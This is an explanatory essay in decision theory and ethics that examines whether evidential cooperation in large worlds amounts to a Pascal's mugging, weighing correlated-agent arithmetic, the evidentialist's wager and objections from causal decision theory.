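# Is evidential cooperation in large worlds a Pascal's mugging?

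## The proposal and the objection

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal in decision theory and ethics that we should give some weight to the values of agents beyond our causal reach, if the universe, or a multiverse containing it, is big enough to hold very many of them. The argument is that our doing so is evidence that agents who decide as we do will give weight to our values. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017) develops the idea at length under an earlier name, multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR).

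One familiar objection likens ECL to a Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger gets money by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for. According to the objection, ECL gives us reason to act only because enormous stakes make up for its doubtful premises. Whether the objection is fair depends on which steps in the argument have small probabilities and how small they are.

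### The donation game

Oesterheld introduces the idea with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, who coined the word "superrationality" in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter, which asks them to reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting each other. Sending C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19 players, while sending D adds $5 to the sender's own. Everyone cares only about their own bank balance. In Hofstadter's version, the players learn that they are all highly rational. In the variant that matters more for ECL, they learn that they think alike about odd problems like this one.

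| | The other 19 all send C | The other 19 all send D |
|---|---|---|
| **She sends C** | $38 | $0 |
| **She sends D** | $43 | $5 |

Sending D pays a player $5 more, whatever the other players send. But if all twenty send D for that reason, each gets $5, instead of the $38 each would have gotten if none had sent D.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act that can be expected to cause the best outcome. One player's letter has no effect on the other nineteen letters, so D is worth $5 more to her whatever she believes about them. Under CDT, she should therefore choose D even if the other players are exact copies of her.

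Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act with the highest expected value. To find an act's expected value, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. She works out those probabilities separately for each act, because her choice is evidence about people who think as she does.

Under EDT, she should cooperate even if the other players resemble her only loosely. Let *p* be the probability that any given other player sends C if she sends C, and let *q* be the probability that the player sends C if she sends D. Sending C has an expected value of 38*p* dollars, and sending D has an expected value of 38*q* + 5 dollars. C therefore has the higher expected value whenever *p* − *q* is greater than 5/38, or about 0.13. With exact copies, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so the expected value is $38 for C and $5 for D. With a looser resemblance,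 say *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.4, it is $22.80 for C and $20.20 for D, so she should still cooperate. If her choice is no evidence about what the others will do, *p* equals *q*, and she should defect under both EDT and CDT.

The difference between *p* and *q* is her acausal influence on another player, meaning how much her own choice changes what she should expect him to do, with no causal link between them. Players she influences in this way are called correlated agents. She sends C to get more money for herself, not out of generosity.

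Philosophers have argued for decades over whether CDT or EDT is right, and CDT has much academic support. However, ECL does not strictly need EDT. It needs some noncausal decision theory, meaning one on which a correlation between your choice and someone else's can be a reason to act. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a 2024 online FAQ by proponents of ECL about objections to the idea, points out that functional decision theory arguably also favours cooperation with a near-copy, because the two choices are logically connected.

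### From twenty players to distant civilizations

Oesterheld thinks superrationality seldom matters on Earth, because people usually have better evidence about how others will behave than their own choice provides. He argues that it matters in practice by adding a hypothesis from physics, that we probably live in a universe or multiverse and can't observe or affect most of it. He uses "multiverse" broadly, so either the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics or a single infinite universe would qualify. Either would probably contain agents who reason about dilemmas like the donation game much as we do. Their goals differ from ours, just as the players in that game have different bank accounts, and each agent can sometimes do a lot for someone else's goals while setting back her own only slightly.

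His example concerns a person who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and who lives where little of it remains. She can keep reducing it, and gain 1 unit by her own values, or she can help bring about a happy society that makes art and does science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about more than suffering. A second agent, far away, cares about art and about how interesting things are. Her world is already full of both, but it also contains wars, blood sports and many miserable animals, and she could relieve some of that misery while giving up little. If the two reason alike, the first agent's decision to give up her 1 unit is evidence that the second will make the matching sacrifice. Under EDT, the first agent should count the relief of suffering in that distant world among the expected results of her choice, although neither agent will ever learn that the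 other exists.

Oesterheld argues that we should help even agents who cannot help us, since our choice may also correlate with the choices of agents who can help us but whom we cannot help. This differs from what people usually call acausal trade, in which each party acts only if the other does and may try to simulate the other to check. Under ECL, the general policy is to benefit other participants' values whenever they gain much more than one's own values lose. In the full form of this policy, every participant maximizes the same weighted sum of all the participants' utility functions.

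This assumes a lot. The distant agents have to care about what happens in our part of the world. In an example from the FAQ, an alien who wants only to eat ice cream gains nothing from anything we do. We also have to know roughly what the agents want. Oesterheld claims only that we can get "at least weak evidence" of this, chiefly from what biological and cultural evolution tend to produce. Finally, some of the agents we correlate with must have values different from ours, because an agent who already shares our values needs no bargain to promote them.

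### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

The mugger first appeared in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, threatening to kill an astronomical number of people unless he was given five dollars. Nick Bostrom rewrote the case in 2009 as a dialogue with Blaise Pascal as the victim. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story. Pascal tells a friend about a man in a dark alley who claimed to have magical powers that could grant any finite amount of happy life, and who offered him 1,000 quadrillion days of it in return for his wallet.

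Suppose the money in the wallet would buy Pascal ten happy days, and he thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the man is telling the truth. The offer then has an expected value of 1,000 days, so if Pascal maximizes expected value, he hands over the wallet. If he cuts his estimate by a factor of a trillion, the mugger can multiply the offer by a trillion and bring the expected value back to 1,000 days. Pascal can avoid this only if the probability he assigns to a promise falls at least as fast as the promise grows.

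Philosophers call the general principle behind his trouble fanaticism. It says that for any modest good you could have for certain, and any probability, however small, there is some good large enough that a chance of it at that probability is better. Anyone who maximizes expected value and sets no upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be is a fanatic in this sense. Setting such a limit avoids fanaticism, as does ignoring probabilities below some cutoff, but both remedies have awkward consequences, and some philosophers would rather accept fanaticism.

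High stakes alone don't make a case fanatical. A one-in-ten chance of saving a million lives has high stakes but an ordinary probability. A case can also be fanatical without a mugger. Yudkowsky wondered whether his own resistance came from an instinct against being exploited by arguments that "anyone could make", and that instinct may well be part of why the mugging is so galling. But ECL has no mugger, so if it belongs with Pascal's mugging, that is because of its probabilities and payoffs.

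### Strange, improbable, or fanatical

People who call ECL a Pascal's mugging may have any of several complaints in mind, and they often run them together.

They may mean that its premises are strange. It is certainly odd to treat a decision about one's charitable giving as evidence about aliens. Strangeness can be a reason to recheck an argument and trust it less, but it does not settle how probable the conclusion is. The oddity comes from combining two ideas that, as the FAQ fairly points out, many people already accept without alarm: that the world is very large, and that one should cooperate with a near-twin in a prisoner's dilemma.

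Critics who call evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) a Pascal's mugging may mean that its premises are improbable. For illustration, a moderately sceptical person might give four conditions probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is then about 5 percent. People often act on chances of that size, and householders insure against fires that are much less likely. Someone at 5 percent may still reject ECL because the expected gain is too small to justify the sacrifice, but that would be an ordinary cost-benefit judgement and wouldn't depend on ECL being a Pascal's mugging.

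Or they may mean that ECL's verdict depends on a tiny probability of a vast payoff. Only this reading makes the objection a charge of fanaticism, and it requires strong doubt about the conditions ECL needs. For four conditions to have a joint probability of one in a trillion, each would need, on average, a probability of about one in a thousand given the others. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure that the universe is small, though a convinced causal decision theorist might be that sure that noncausal theories are wrong.

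One rough way to tell the complaints apart is to disregard every possibility with a probability below some very low cutoff, say one in a billion, and see whether the advice changes. The cutoff excludes the mugger's offer. If someone gives ECL's conditions a joint probability of 5 percent, they are well above the cutoff, so any objection she has to the advice must rest on something other than low probability.

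### Who has raised the objection

The Pascal's mugging objection comes readily to mind but rarely appears in print, and then mostly in the work of people answering it. Oesterheld's paper has separate headings for infinite ethics and for the objection that we are too uncertain about distant agents' values, but none for Pascal's mugging. He comes closest to it in footnote 14, in his discussion of whether the correlations between agents are strong enough. There he uses an analogy with drawing coloured balls from a box to explain why weak correlations need not be a problem.

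The FAQ includes the question "Is this a Pascal's mugging?" It was online by May 2024 as a companion to *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, an introduction to ECL by Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil. The FAQ's writers describe that introduction as their own; Sylvester Kollin contributed the part on the case against CDT. The writers say they compiled the list from objections that kept coming up in conversation, so critics evidently do raise this one, but they name none of them. Their short answer is "We don't think so", because neither a large world nor action-guiding noncausal effects seem all that unlikely.

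The comments beneath the FAQ on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, do not supply the missing critic. The sharpest comment attacks the case against CDT. The commenter writes that thought experiments almost never generate evidence, finds the ones in the FAQ underspecified, and would give up several other assumptions before accepting "a theory that basically defies known physics". This commenter objects that the theory is strange and improbable, but never claims that ECL's advice depends on a tiny chance of a vast reward. Another commenter addresses the Pascalian question directly and sides with the proponents, arguing that acausal influence is "not only not Pascalian" but can make other long shots, such as voting, more likely to do a large amount of good across the multiverse.

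Longer criticisms of ECL make a different objection. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, suggests that we should plausibly expect agents to correlate much more strongly with those who share their values than with those who do not. If so, there is little to gain from compromising with agents who have different values, even for a reader who does not object to fanaticism. *Why I think ECL shouldn’t make you update your cause prio*, a post on the forum LessWrong drafted in 2023, argues that ECL should not change which causes a person puts first. Its author has since written that DiGiovanni makes the same case better.

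### The objection in premises

No critic seems to have spelled out the charge step by step. The following is a fair reconstruction.

1. ECL changes what we should do only if the world is large, some noncausal decision theory is right, our choices correlate with those of agents whose values differ from ours, and we know enough about those values to serve them.
2. It is improbable that all of these conditions hold.
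3. ECL's advice survives this improbability only because the stakes would be enormous if they did hold.
4. Reasoning that reaches its verdict through a tiny probability of an enormous payoff should not guide action.

The conclusion is that ECL should not guide action, but the argument has a gap. The second premise is about improbable things and the fourth is about tiny probabilities, and a 5 percent chance is improbable but not tiny. To close the gap, a critic has to either defend a much stronger version of the second premise or find a tiny probability somewhere other than in the four conditions.

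The proponents' short answer is also incomplete, because it defends only two of the four conditions in the first premise, a large world and noncausal reasoning. It doesn't defend the correlation with agents of other values, which DiGiovanni disputes, or our knowledge of what those agents want. The FAQ addresses some of the remaining difficulties under other questions, including how agents with very different options could settle on the same compromise. It mentions unpublished work arguing that this problem alone makes ECL irrelevant, but says that such problems "only dampen the expected value" of acting on ECL. A critic will recognize the third premise in that reply, because it treats each new doubt as another discount that the stakes are large enough to absorb. The reply is harmless if the discounts are moderate, but if there are enough of them, or if one is severe, it becomes the pattern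 of reasoning that the critic objects to.

A tiny probability could enter at either of two places, and the FAQ treats them separately. The first is a person's credence in noncausal decision theory. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (Vallinder 2020) argues that an altruist who mostly believes CDT should still act on EDT because more is at stake if EDT is true, so someone nearly certain of CDT might follow ECL. The proponents concede that the charge of Pascal's mugging is valid against someone who follows ECL for this reason. The second is a person's influence on any single distant agent, which is the gap between *p* and *q* in the donation game. That gap can be tiny even for someone who has no doubts about EDT, the size of the universe or anything else in the first premise.

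## A small influence on each of very many agents

Suppose that acausal influence is real and the universe is large, but that our influence on any one distant agent is tiny. In the donation game, cooperating was the better choice under EDT only if our influence on each of the other 19 players was above about 13 percentage points. With a billion other players, any influence above 2.5 in a billion on each would be enough. This looks a lot like the mugger's offer, because the case for cooperating multiplies a tiny probability by a vast number.

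Oesterheld accepts that the influence is weak. Thought experiments about superrationality usually involve near-copies, and few real agents are near-copies of us. He is willing to assume that 99.99 percent of agents don't correlate with us at all on whether to cooperate, since many of them have probably never heard of the idea. If we cooperate, we will benefit many of these free riders and get nothing back, but he thinks that doesn't matter if enough agents do correlate with us. Suppose a billion do, and our cooperating makes each of them one percentage point more likely to cooperate. We should then expect 10 million more cooperators than if we defected.

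In footnote 14 he grants that the arithmetic resembles Pascal's mugging, because both multiply a very small number by a very large one. But in the mugging the small number is the probability of getting the whole reward, while ECL has a separate small probability for each agent. If these are nearly independent of one another, a large total effect is very likely.

His illustration is a box of 1,000,000 balls, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being blue. Although any particular ball is almost certainly not blue, the box almost certainly holds about 1,000 blue balls. The standard deviation is about 32, so the number will nearly always fall between 900 and 1,100. The chance that the box holds no blue balls is 0.999 to the power of a million, which is less than 10⁻⁴³⁰. Pascal, by contrast, gets a single draw. If the mugger is lying, Pascal gets nothing, and a bigger promise doesn't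 make the mugger more likely to be telling the truth.

The example also shows that a cutoff for very small probabilities only makes sense if we apply it to the total outcome. Suppose we had a one-in-ten-billion chance of moving any given agent, and there were a quadrillion agents. If the influences were independent, we would almost certainly move about 100,000 agents. But someone who took the agents one at a time and ignored every probability below one in a billion would conclude that we influence nobody.

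Another difference is that the mugger wants the same wallet however much he promises, while in ECL what we give up can grow along with the benefit, because our cooperation is also evidence that agents who share our values will devote less to those values. Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil therefore argue in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* that in a large enough population, the case for cooperating depends on the ratio of our influence on agents with other values to our influence on agents who share ours, rather than on the absolute level of our influence. They call the size of this ratio "highly contested", and DiGiovanni is among those who suspect it is too low to justify cooperating, in which case adding more agents of both kinds won't help.

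### Influences in the wrong direction

Small influences add up to a large one only if they don't cancel out. Some agents might correlate negatively with us, so that our cooperating makes it more likely that they defect.

Oesterheld doubts that many agents' decisions correlate negatively with ours. Suppose we think that 0.1 percent of the evolved agents who have considered superrational cooperation decide in favour of it, and we then learn that one randomly chosen agent has done so. We would naturally raise our estimate a little. If that agent's decision correlated negatively with those of the rest, we would have to lower it. A few agents may reason much as we do and then do the opposite, but he sees no reason why evolution would produce many of them.

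An agent might also try to make her choices correlate negatively with other agents' choices, so that she can defect while everyone else cooperates. Oesterheld argues that she would gain nothing by it. If her choices don't correlate with theirs to begin with, she can simply defect. If they correlate positively, making this change is evidence that the others are making it too.

Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues by induction that negatively correlated agents are probably a minority. Each of us knows many people who reason roughly as we do, and it would be a surprising coincidence if most distant agents were negatively correlated with us. A negatively correlated minority would reduce our total influence without making it small. If 60 percent of a billion agents did whatever we did and 40 percent did the opposite, there would still be 200 million more cooperators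 if we cooperated than if we didn't.

Oesterheld adds that if each of *n* agents scores 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, the average covariance between pairs of agents' scores cannot be lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)). The covariance of two agents' scores is positive if they tend to match and negative if they tend to differ.

Oesterheld's figure follows from the variance of the total number of cooperators, which equals the sum of the *n* individual variances plus *n*(*n* − 1) times the average covariance. A score that is always 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the individual variances sum to at most *n*/4. Since the variance of the total can't be negative, the average covariance can't be below −(*n*/4) ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)), which simplifies to −1/(4(*n* − 1)).

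With a billion agents, an average agent's covariances with all the others therefore add up to somewhere between −1/4 and nearly 250 million. If each agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, dividing these covariances by 1/4 gives the agent's acausal influence. So an average agent's cooperation is evidence of at most one fewer cooperator among all the others, but it could be evidence of nearly a billion more.

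This is reassuring only if we are average, as Oesterheld acknowledges. The limit on the average also allows a split that would be disastrous for ECL. There could be two camps of half a billion agents each, where everyone within a camp always makes the same choice and the two camps always make opposite choices. The average covariance would then be exactly at the lower limit, so your net influence on everyone else would amount to only one agent. But your cooperation would be evidence that all half a billion agents in the other camp will defect. If the camps also had different values, those would be exactly the agents whose help you wanted. Nothing suggests that the universe is split this way.

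Oesterheld also tentatively suggests that if we are unsure about the covariances, we should act as though positive ones dominate, because otherwise our influence would be negligible. He says that whether this works depends on how probable we think each possibility is. This wager would be Pascalian for somebody who thought it extremely unlikely that positive covariances dominate.

### When every influence depends on one condition

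*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* distinguishes two things "a small influence" can mean. We might give every agent a slight push. If each of a billion agents devotes an extra 0.1 percent of her resources to other agents' values, the total equals all the resources of a million agents. Or we might have a small chance of changing each agent's decision. Oesterheld's balls illustrate this second case, in which it matters whether the influences are independent.

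The proponents concede that ECL would be a Pascal's mugging if a small influence meant a low probability of influencing all the agents and a high probability of influencing none. To see why, suppose that whoever filled Oesterheld's box made a single random choice, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of using only blue balls and otherwise using none. Each ball still has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being blue, and the expected number of blue balls is still 1,000. But there is now a 99.9 percent chance that the box contains no blue balls, however large it is.

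To make the concession exact, suppose that we influence nobody unless some shared condition holds. The condition might be that a noncausal decision theory is right, or that minds which reason like ours are common in the universe. Let *q* be the probability that the condition holds, and let *p* be the chance of influencing each of *N* agents if it does. (These are not the *p* and *q* of the donation game.) The expected number of agents we influence is *qpN*. If the influences are independent given the condition, the chance that we influence anyone is *q* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ). As *N* grows, this chance approaches *q* but never exceeds it.

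| *q* | *p* | *N* | Expected number moved | Chance of moving anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 1 billion | 3 million | about 0.3 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 1 billion | 0.00001 | about 10⁻¹² |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 300 quintillion | 3 million | about 10⁻¹² |

If *q* is 0.3, acting on ECL is an ordinary gamble. But if *q* is one in a trillion, a billion agents are too few to matter, and ECL looks attractive again only if we suppose that there are 300 quintillion. Raising *N* to make up for a tiny *q* is like the mugger raising his offer, and the critic is right to object to it.

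The proponents' concession is a little too narrow because it covers only fully correlated influences. In the last row of the table, the influences are independent once the condition holds, yet the case is still Pascalian. Conversely, fully correlated influences would be unobjectionable if *q* were 0.3. A weak influence on each agent (a small *p*) is not a problem by itself if *N* is large. The proponents doubt that anyone would give *q* a tiny value without being very confident in CDT, but that is a separate dispute.

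Full independence is unrealistic too. If a billion agents resemble us closely enough for our choice to be evidence about theirs, they presumably resemble one another as well. Suppose that every pair of agents, including pairs that include us, has a correlation of 0.01, and that each agent is as likely to cooperate as to defect. Our cooperating still raises the expected number of cooperators by 10 million. But the number of cooperators now has a standard deviation of about 50 million, because agents who think alike tend to make the same choice. Unlike in the case of the balls, we could not be nearly certain of a noticeable difference. If the number of cooperators roughly follows a bell curve, the probability that most of the billion cooperate is about 54 percent if we cooperate and about 46 percent if we defect. This effect is smaller than the one claimed in footnote 14, but a change of eight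 percentage points is far too large to count as a Pascal's mugging.

### Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?

To put numbers on the FAQ commenter's point about voting, suppose that each vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding its election, and that our voting is evidence that a billion people in a billion separate elections will vote too. We should expect those votes to decide about 100 elections, and the chance that they decide none is about e⁻¹⁰⁰.

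The same commenter points out a limit, which is that correlated agents tend to have the same biases and face many of the same unknown facts, such as which kinds of creatures are conscious. If we have misjudged the candidates, voters who think like us have probably misjudged theirs. The commenter's solution is to consider each possible answer to the shared questions separately. For each answer, we can rely on the law of large numbers, under which the average result of many independent trials will be close to the expected value. Then we weight each result by the probability of its answer and combine them.

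Wilkinson uses repetition to argue more generally that anyone who accepts EDT must in practice be risk-neutral in moral decisions. Suppose someone would rather save one person for certain than have a 1-in-37 chance of saving 38. We can represent this attitude by scoring each outcome as the square root of the number of lives saved. The certain rescue scores 1, while the gamble has an expected score of about 0.17. If each option is repeated 1,000 times with independent results, the certain rescues save 1,000 people and score 31.6. The gambles save about 1,027 people on average and have an expected score of about 31.9, so the same person should now prefer the gambles.

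Wilkinson argues that under EDT, every moral choice resembles the repeated one, because vast numbers of correlated agents face similar choices and saving a life matters as much far away as nearby. For any finite number of agents, some forms of risk aversion would still favour the safe option. But if there are infinitely many, the option with the higher expected value is practically guaranteed to produce the better world, at least if we compare infinite worlds by adding up the value in larger and larger regions. Wilkinson holds that the probability of there being infinitely many correlated agents need only be 0.01 or even 0.001, which is low but still far higher than one in a trillion.

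The argument is much weaker where agents face the same unknown facts. Wilkinson allows that one agent's results may be evidence about another's, but relies on a version of the law of large numbers that requires this connection to fade towards zero. Wilkinson thinks it will, because the results of our choices should be weaker and weaker evidence about results farther away. That is plausible for roulette wheels, but not for whether creatures with nervous systems like those of insects are conscious, because the answer doesn't change with distance.

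Suppose we can either do 1 unit of good for certain or help insects, which would do 20 units of good if they are conscious and none if they aren't. If we think there is a 10 percent chance that they are conscious, helping them has the higher expected value, 2 units against 1. If *N* agents all choose as we do, choosing the certain good produces *N* units, with a square-root score of √*N*. Helping insects has a 10 percent chance of producing 20*N* units and otherwise produces nothing, so its expected score is 0.1 × √(20*N*), or about 0.45√*N*. The cautious person should therefore prefer the certain good however large *N* is.

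An evidentialist can therefore still be risk-averse about shared facts, even if repetition makes it pointless to be risk-averse about independent luck. Whether a noncausal decision theory is right is also a shared fact, and adding more agents doesn't make the theory more likely to be right.

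## Acting on a theory one thinks improbable

More agents raise the stakes if a noncausal decision theory is right, so someone who thinks CDT is probably correct might still follow ECL. The main argument for doing so is the evidentialist's wager, which Vallinder and four co-authors published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2021. William MacAskill came up with the central argument, and the other three co-authors, Oesterheld, Carl Shulman and Johannes Treutlein, had each thought of it independently.

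### The wager in numbers

Vallinder and co-authors begin with Moral Newcomb, an altruistic version of Newcomb's problem. An altruist can take either box B alone or both boxes, A and B. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a predictor, who is right 99 percent of the time, expected her to take B alone, and is empty otherwise.

Under CDT she should take both boxes, because nothing she does now can change what is in B, and taking A saves one more life either way. Under EDT she should take only B. Taking only B saves an expected 0.99 × 10, or 9.9, lives. Taking both saves an expected 1.1, one from the certain dose and 0.1 from the 1 percent chance of ten more. So taking only B is better by 8.8 lives under EDT, while taking both is better by one life under CDT.

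Suppose she gives EDT a credence of only 1 percent and weights what is at stake under each theory by her credence in it. One-boxing then scores 0.01 × 8.8, or 0.088, and two-boxing scores 0.99. She should take both boxes unless something multiplies the stakes under EDT by at least 11.25.

Correlated agents can raise the stakes under EDT. Suppose other altruists face the same choice, and each is one percentage point more likely to take one box if she does. Each of them then adds 0.088 lives to the stakes under EDT and none under CDT. With 1,025 of them, the stakes under EDT come to 99 lives. One percent of 99 is 0.99, so she breaks even, and with any more agents, taking one box is the better choice.

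The same sum shows how many agents she would need at other credences.

| Her credence in EDT | Agents needed, each correlated at 1 percent |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 3 |
| 1 percent | 1,025 |
| One in a million | about 11 million |
| One in a trillion | about 11 trillion |

Following EDT with a 1 percent credence in it is an ordinary gamble, but with a one-in-a-trillion credence it is a Pascal's mugging. "The Evidentialist's Wager" concludes only that an altruist should typically follow EDT even if her credence in CDT is "significantly higher", which suggests the upper rows of the table. But the paper's own figures extend the argument to the bottom row. It cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ future human lives. If one in 500 of those people faced such problems and correlated with her at 1 percent, there would be 20 trillion correlated agents, more than enough for someone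 with a one-in-a-trillion credence.

Because of these future people, the wager also doesn't need a multiverse. However, it is a wager on EDT, not on ECL as such. In Moral Newcomb, every correlated agent who takes one box saves lives, which is what the altruist wants. Under ECL, she would serve other agents' values in the hope that they will serve hers, and if EDT doesn't favour that exchange, raising the stakes won't change that.

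### Hedging and a common scale

The calculation assumes that it is rational to hedge between decision theories instead of following the correct one, or the one that seems most likely. Vallinder and co-authors support this with variations on Newcomb's problem. In one, box A may hold a million doses of the cure and box B holds a stick of gum. Most of us would leave the gum, even if we leaned towards CDT. In another, a book from the distant future settles which decision theory is correct, and reading it costs $5. With ten lives at stake, it would seem reckless not to pay. But if all that matters is acting on the correct theory, paying is a mistake, because whichever theory is correct, the agent would do better to follow it straight away and keep the $5.

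These cases give us good reason to hedge at ordinary credences, but much weaker reason to hedge at a credence of one in a trillion, because our reactions to them come from taking both theories seriously.

Hedging also leads to a regress. To weigh CDT against EDT, an agent needs a second theory of how to weigh them, and she will be uncertain about that one too. She should presumably give some credence to My Favourite Theory, the view that she should follow the theory she finds most probable and never hedge. Vallinder and co-authors call the regress "a major challenge", assume that it has a solution, and leave open whether we ought to hedge at all.

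The calculation also needs a common scale on which lives at stake under EDT can be compared with lives at stake under CDT. Their answer to this is persuasive. An outcome has the same value under both theories, but each multiplies that value by a different probability. EDT uses the probability of the outcome given that she does the act, while CDT uses the probability that the outcome would come about if she did it. So she can use one value function for both.

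A critic might say that this is biased towards EDT. Vallinder and co-authors reply with a case in which the stakes are higher under CDT. An altruist can take $10,000 for charity for certain, alongside a box that may hold another $20,000. Her evil twin faces the same choice with half the money and will spend his winnings undoing her good work. Her choice is worth $10,000 under CDT but only $4,800 under EDT, because he will probably do whatever she does. This answers the charge that the scale itself is biased. But they also think such cases are rare, so EDT will nearly always win in practice.

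### When any credence is enough

Many leading cosmological theories imply that the universe is infinite. If it is, and every physically possible arrangement of matter occurs infinitely often, the altruist has infinitely many exact copies facing her choice. In standard arithmetic, infinitely many groups of ten lives add up to the same total as infinitely many single lives, so EDT would be indifferent between the boxes, even though having infinitely many copies seems to make the case for the wager overwhelming.

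Vallinder and co-authors avoid this by comparing the expected value of each act within larger and larger regions centred on the altruist. As the region grows, the stakes under EDT grow without limit, while under CDT they stay at one life. So "for any non-zero credence in EDT", one-boxing has the higher expected value in every region above a certain size.

The infinite case resembles Pascal's original wager on the existence of God even more than it resembles the mugging. A mugger has to raise his offer whenever his victim becomes more doubtful, but an infinite payoff outweighs any doubt short of certainty.

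There are two ways to resist the wager. One is to reject its method of comparing infinite worlds. Vallinder and co-authors acknowledge that this method conflicts with the principle that if two worlds contain the same people, and everyone is at least as well off in the first, then the first is at least as good. Under their method, moving people around can change which act is better, even if everyone's welfare stays the same. But accepting the principle, along with some other plausible assumptions, makes a great many infinite worlds incomparable. They therefore claim only that someone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably endorse a view that supports the wager.

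The other way to resist the argument is to reject its assumption that, however low one's credence, some difference in stakes is large enough to make hedging rational. The argument allows for any view about how large that difference must be at a given credence. But the assumption is fanaticism applied to decision theories, and someone who accepts the fourth premise of the mugging objection will deny it.

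### How sure can anyone be of CDT?

The proponents of ECL don't defend the wager in its extreme form. They concede that the mugging objection applies to that form, and admit in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* to "a discomfort with wagering on philosophical worldviews that we think are absurd". But they argue that nobody should be confident enough of CDT for the objection to apply.

That defence doesn't require much. In the earlier illustration, a moderately sceptical person gave ECL's four conditions a joint probability of about 5 percent, based partly on a probability of 0.5 for noncausal decision theory. Lowering the 0.5 to 0.01 and keeping the other figures gives a joint probability of about one in a thousand. Someone who is 99 percent sure of CDT may well think ECL a poor bet, but the probability she gives it is far above one in a trillion.

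The best reason not to be much surer than that is a case by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, which the FAQ reproduces. You must choose between two bets on whether the past will cause you to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if it does and loses $1 if it doesn't. Bet 2 wins $1 if it does and loses $10 if it doesn't. You can't change the past, and Bet 1 pays $9 more either way, so Ahmed argues that under CDT you should take it. But if you take Bet 1, the past didn't cause you to take Bet 2, so you lose $1, whereas if you take Bet 2, you can expect to win $1.

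The FAQ also cites Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument that someone who follows CDT will accept a series of bets that is sure to lose money. Neither argument is conclusive. Some philosophers have tried to amend CDT to deal with Ahmed's bets, and others question whether those bets pose a genuine decision problem. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's case, a version of CDT that requires sticking to plans made in advance avoids the sure loss.

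One can also doubt CDT without believing a theory that supports ECL. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment holds that Ahmed's cases support EDT but that Newcomb cases support CDT, and proposes a new theory to get both right. Cooperating with a distant agent who thinks like you is much more like one-boxing than like betting on the past. So a reader could find Ahmed's example decisive against CDT, adopt something like Kment's view, and still see little reason to cooperate. The relevant credence is in the theories that favour cooperation, which may be much lower than one's credence that CDT is wrong.

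It is still hard to justify a credence in EDT as low as one in a trillion. Vallinder et al. cite a 2014 survey in which more philosophers favour CDT, but they point out that a number of well-informed decision theorists endorse EDT. Giving EDT one chance in a trillion amounts to claiming that one could make a trillion judgements on questions this contested and expect to be wrong about once, and few people have earned that much trust in their philosophical judgement.

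The forum commenter who rejected the FAQ's thought experiments might disagree, because if such cases almost never generate evidence, Ahmed's bets shouldn't lower anyone's confidence in CDT. But the commenter's view also removes much of the support for CDT, since some academics regard two-boxing in Newcomb's problem as a decisive point in its favour. Causal reasoning still has a good record in everyday decisions, but the two theories rarely recommend different choices there. Distrust of thought experiments is therefore a better reason to be unsure about CDT than to be certain of it.

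### Wagering on a large world

ECL can also rest on a bet about the size of the universe. The podcast The Filan Cabinet (2025) introduced an August episode with Oesterheld by describing ECL as an idea for people who think there is "at least some small probability of a very large multiverse". Taken literally, this means that even a convinced evidentialist could be acting on a small probability. But it is a one-line summary for listeners, and Oesterheld's 2017 paper makes the stronger assumption that a large world is probable.

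Other proponents assume the same. Treutlein (2023) writes in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that "there probably is a large or infinite universe", citing the cosmologist Max Tegmark. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* goes further and describes an infinite multiverse as "arguably even favored by the majority of experts". Both quotations come from advocates writing about a field that isn't theirs, and the second is hedged with "arguably". But the mugging objection depends on near-certainty that the universe contains few agents beyond our reach, not just doubt about whether most cosmologists agree. It is hard to see what could justify that near-certainty, since we can't observe what lies beyond our horizon.

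Treutlein (2018), in *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality*, had already used wagers to argue that evidential cooperation in large worlds has implications for action. Whether a wager is Pascalian depends on how improbable its favoured hypothesis is, so the same wager can be reasonable for one person and fanatical for another who thinks the hypothesis much less likely.

Oesterheld gives a prudential argument for acting as though positive correlations dominate. Suppose we think there is a 10 percent chance that a billion agents each become one percentage point more likely to cooperate if we do, and a 90 percent chance that the positive and negative influences cancel out. Cooperating then produces 1 million more cooperators in expectation, and a 10 percent chance is too high for this to be a Pascal's mugging.

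The argument faces a different difficulty if we fear that negative correlations dominate. Vallinder and co-authors remark that it would be a striking coincidence if correlated and anti-correlated agents were evenly balanced. That is true, but we also need to know which kind is more common. If we thought an imbalance in either direction equally likely and equally large, our expected influence on the others would be zero, however many there were. If we thought it 51 percent likely that positive correlations dominate, a large enough population would again make cooperating look very important, even though there would be a 49 percent chance that it did harm on the same scale. That bet would be risky, but it would not depend on a tiny probability.

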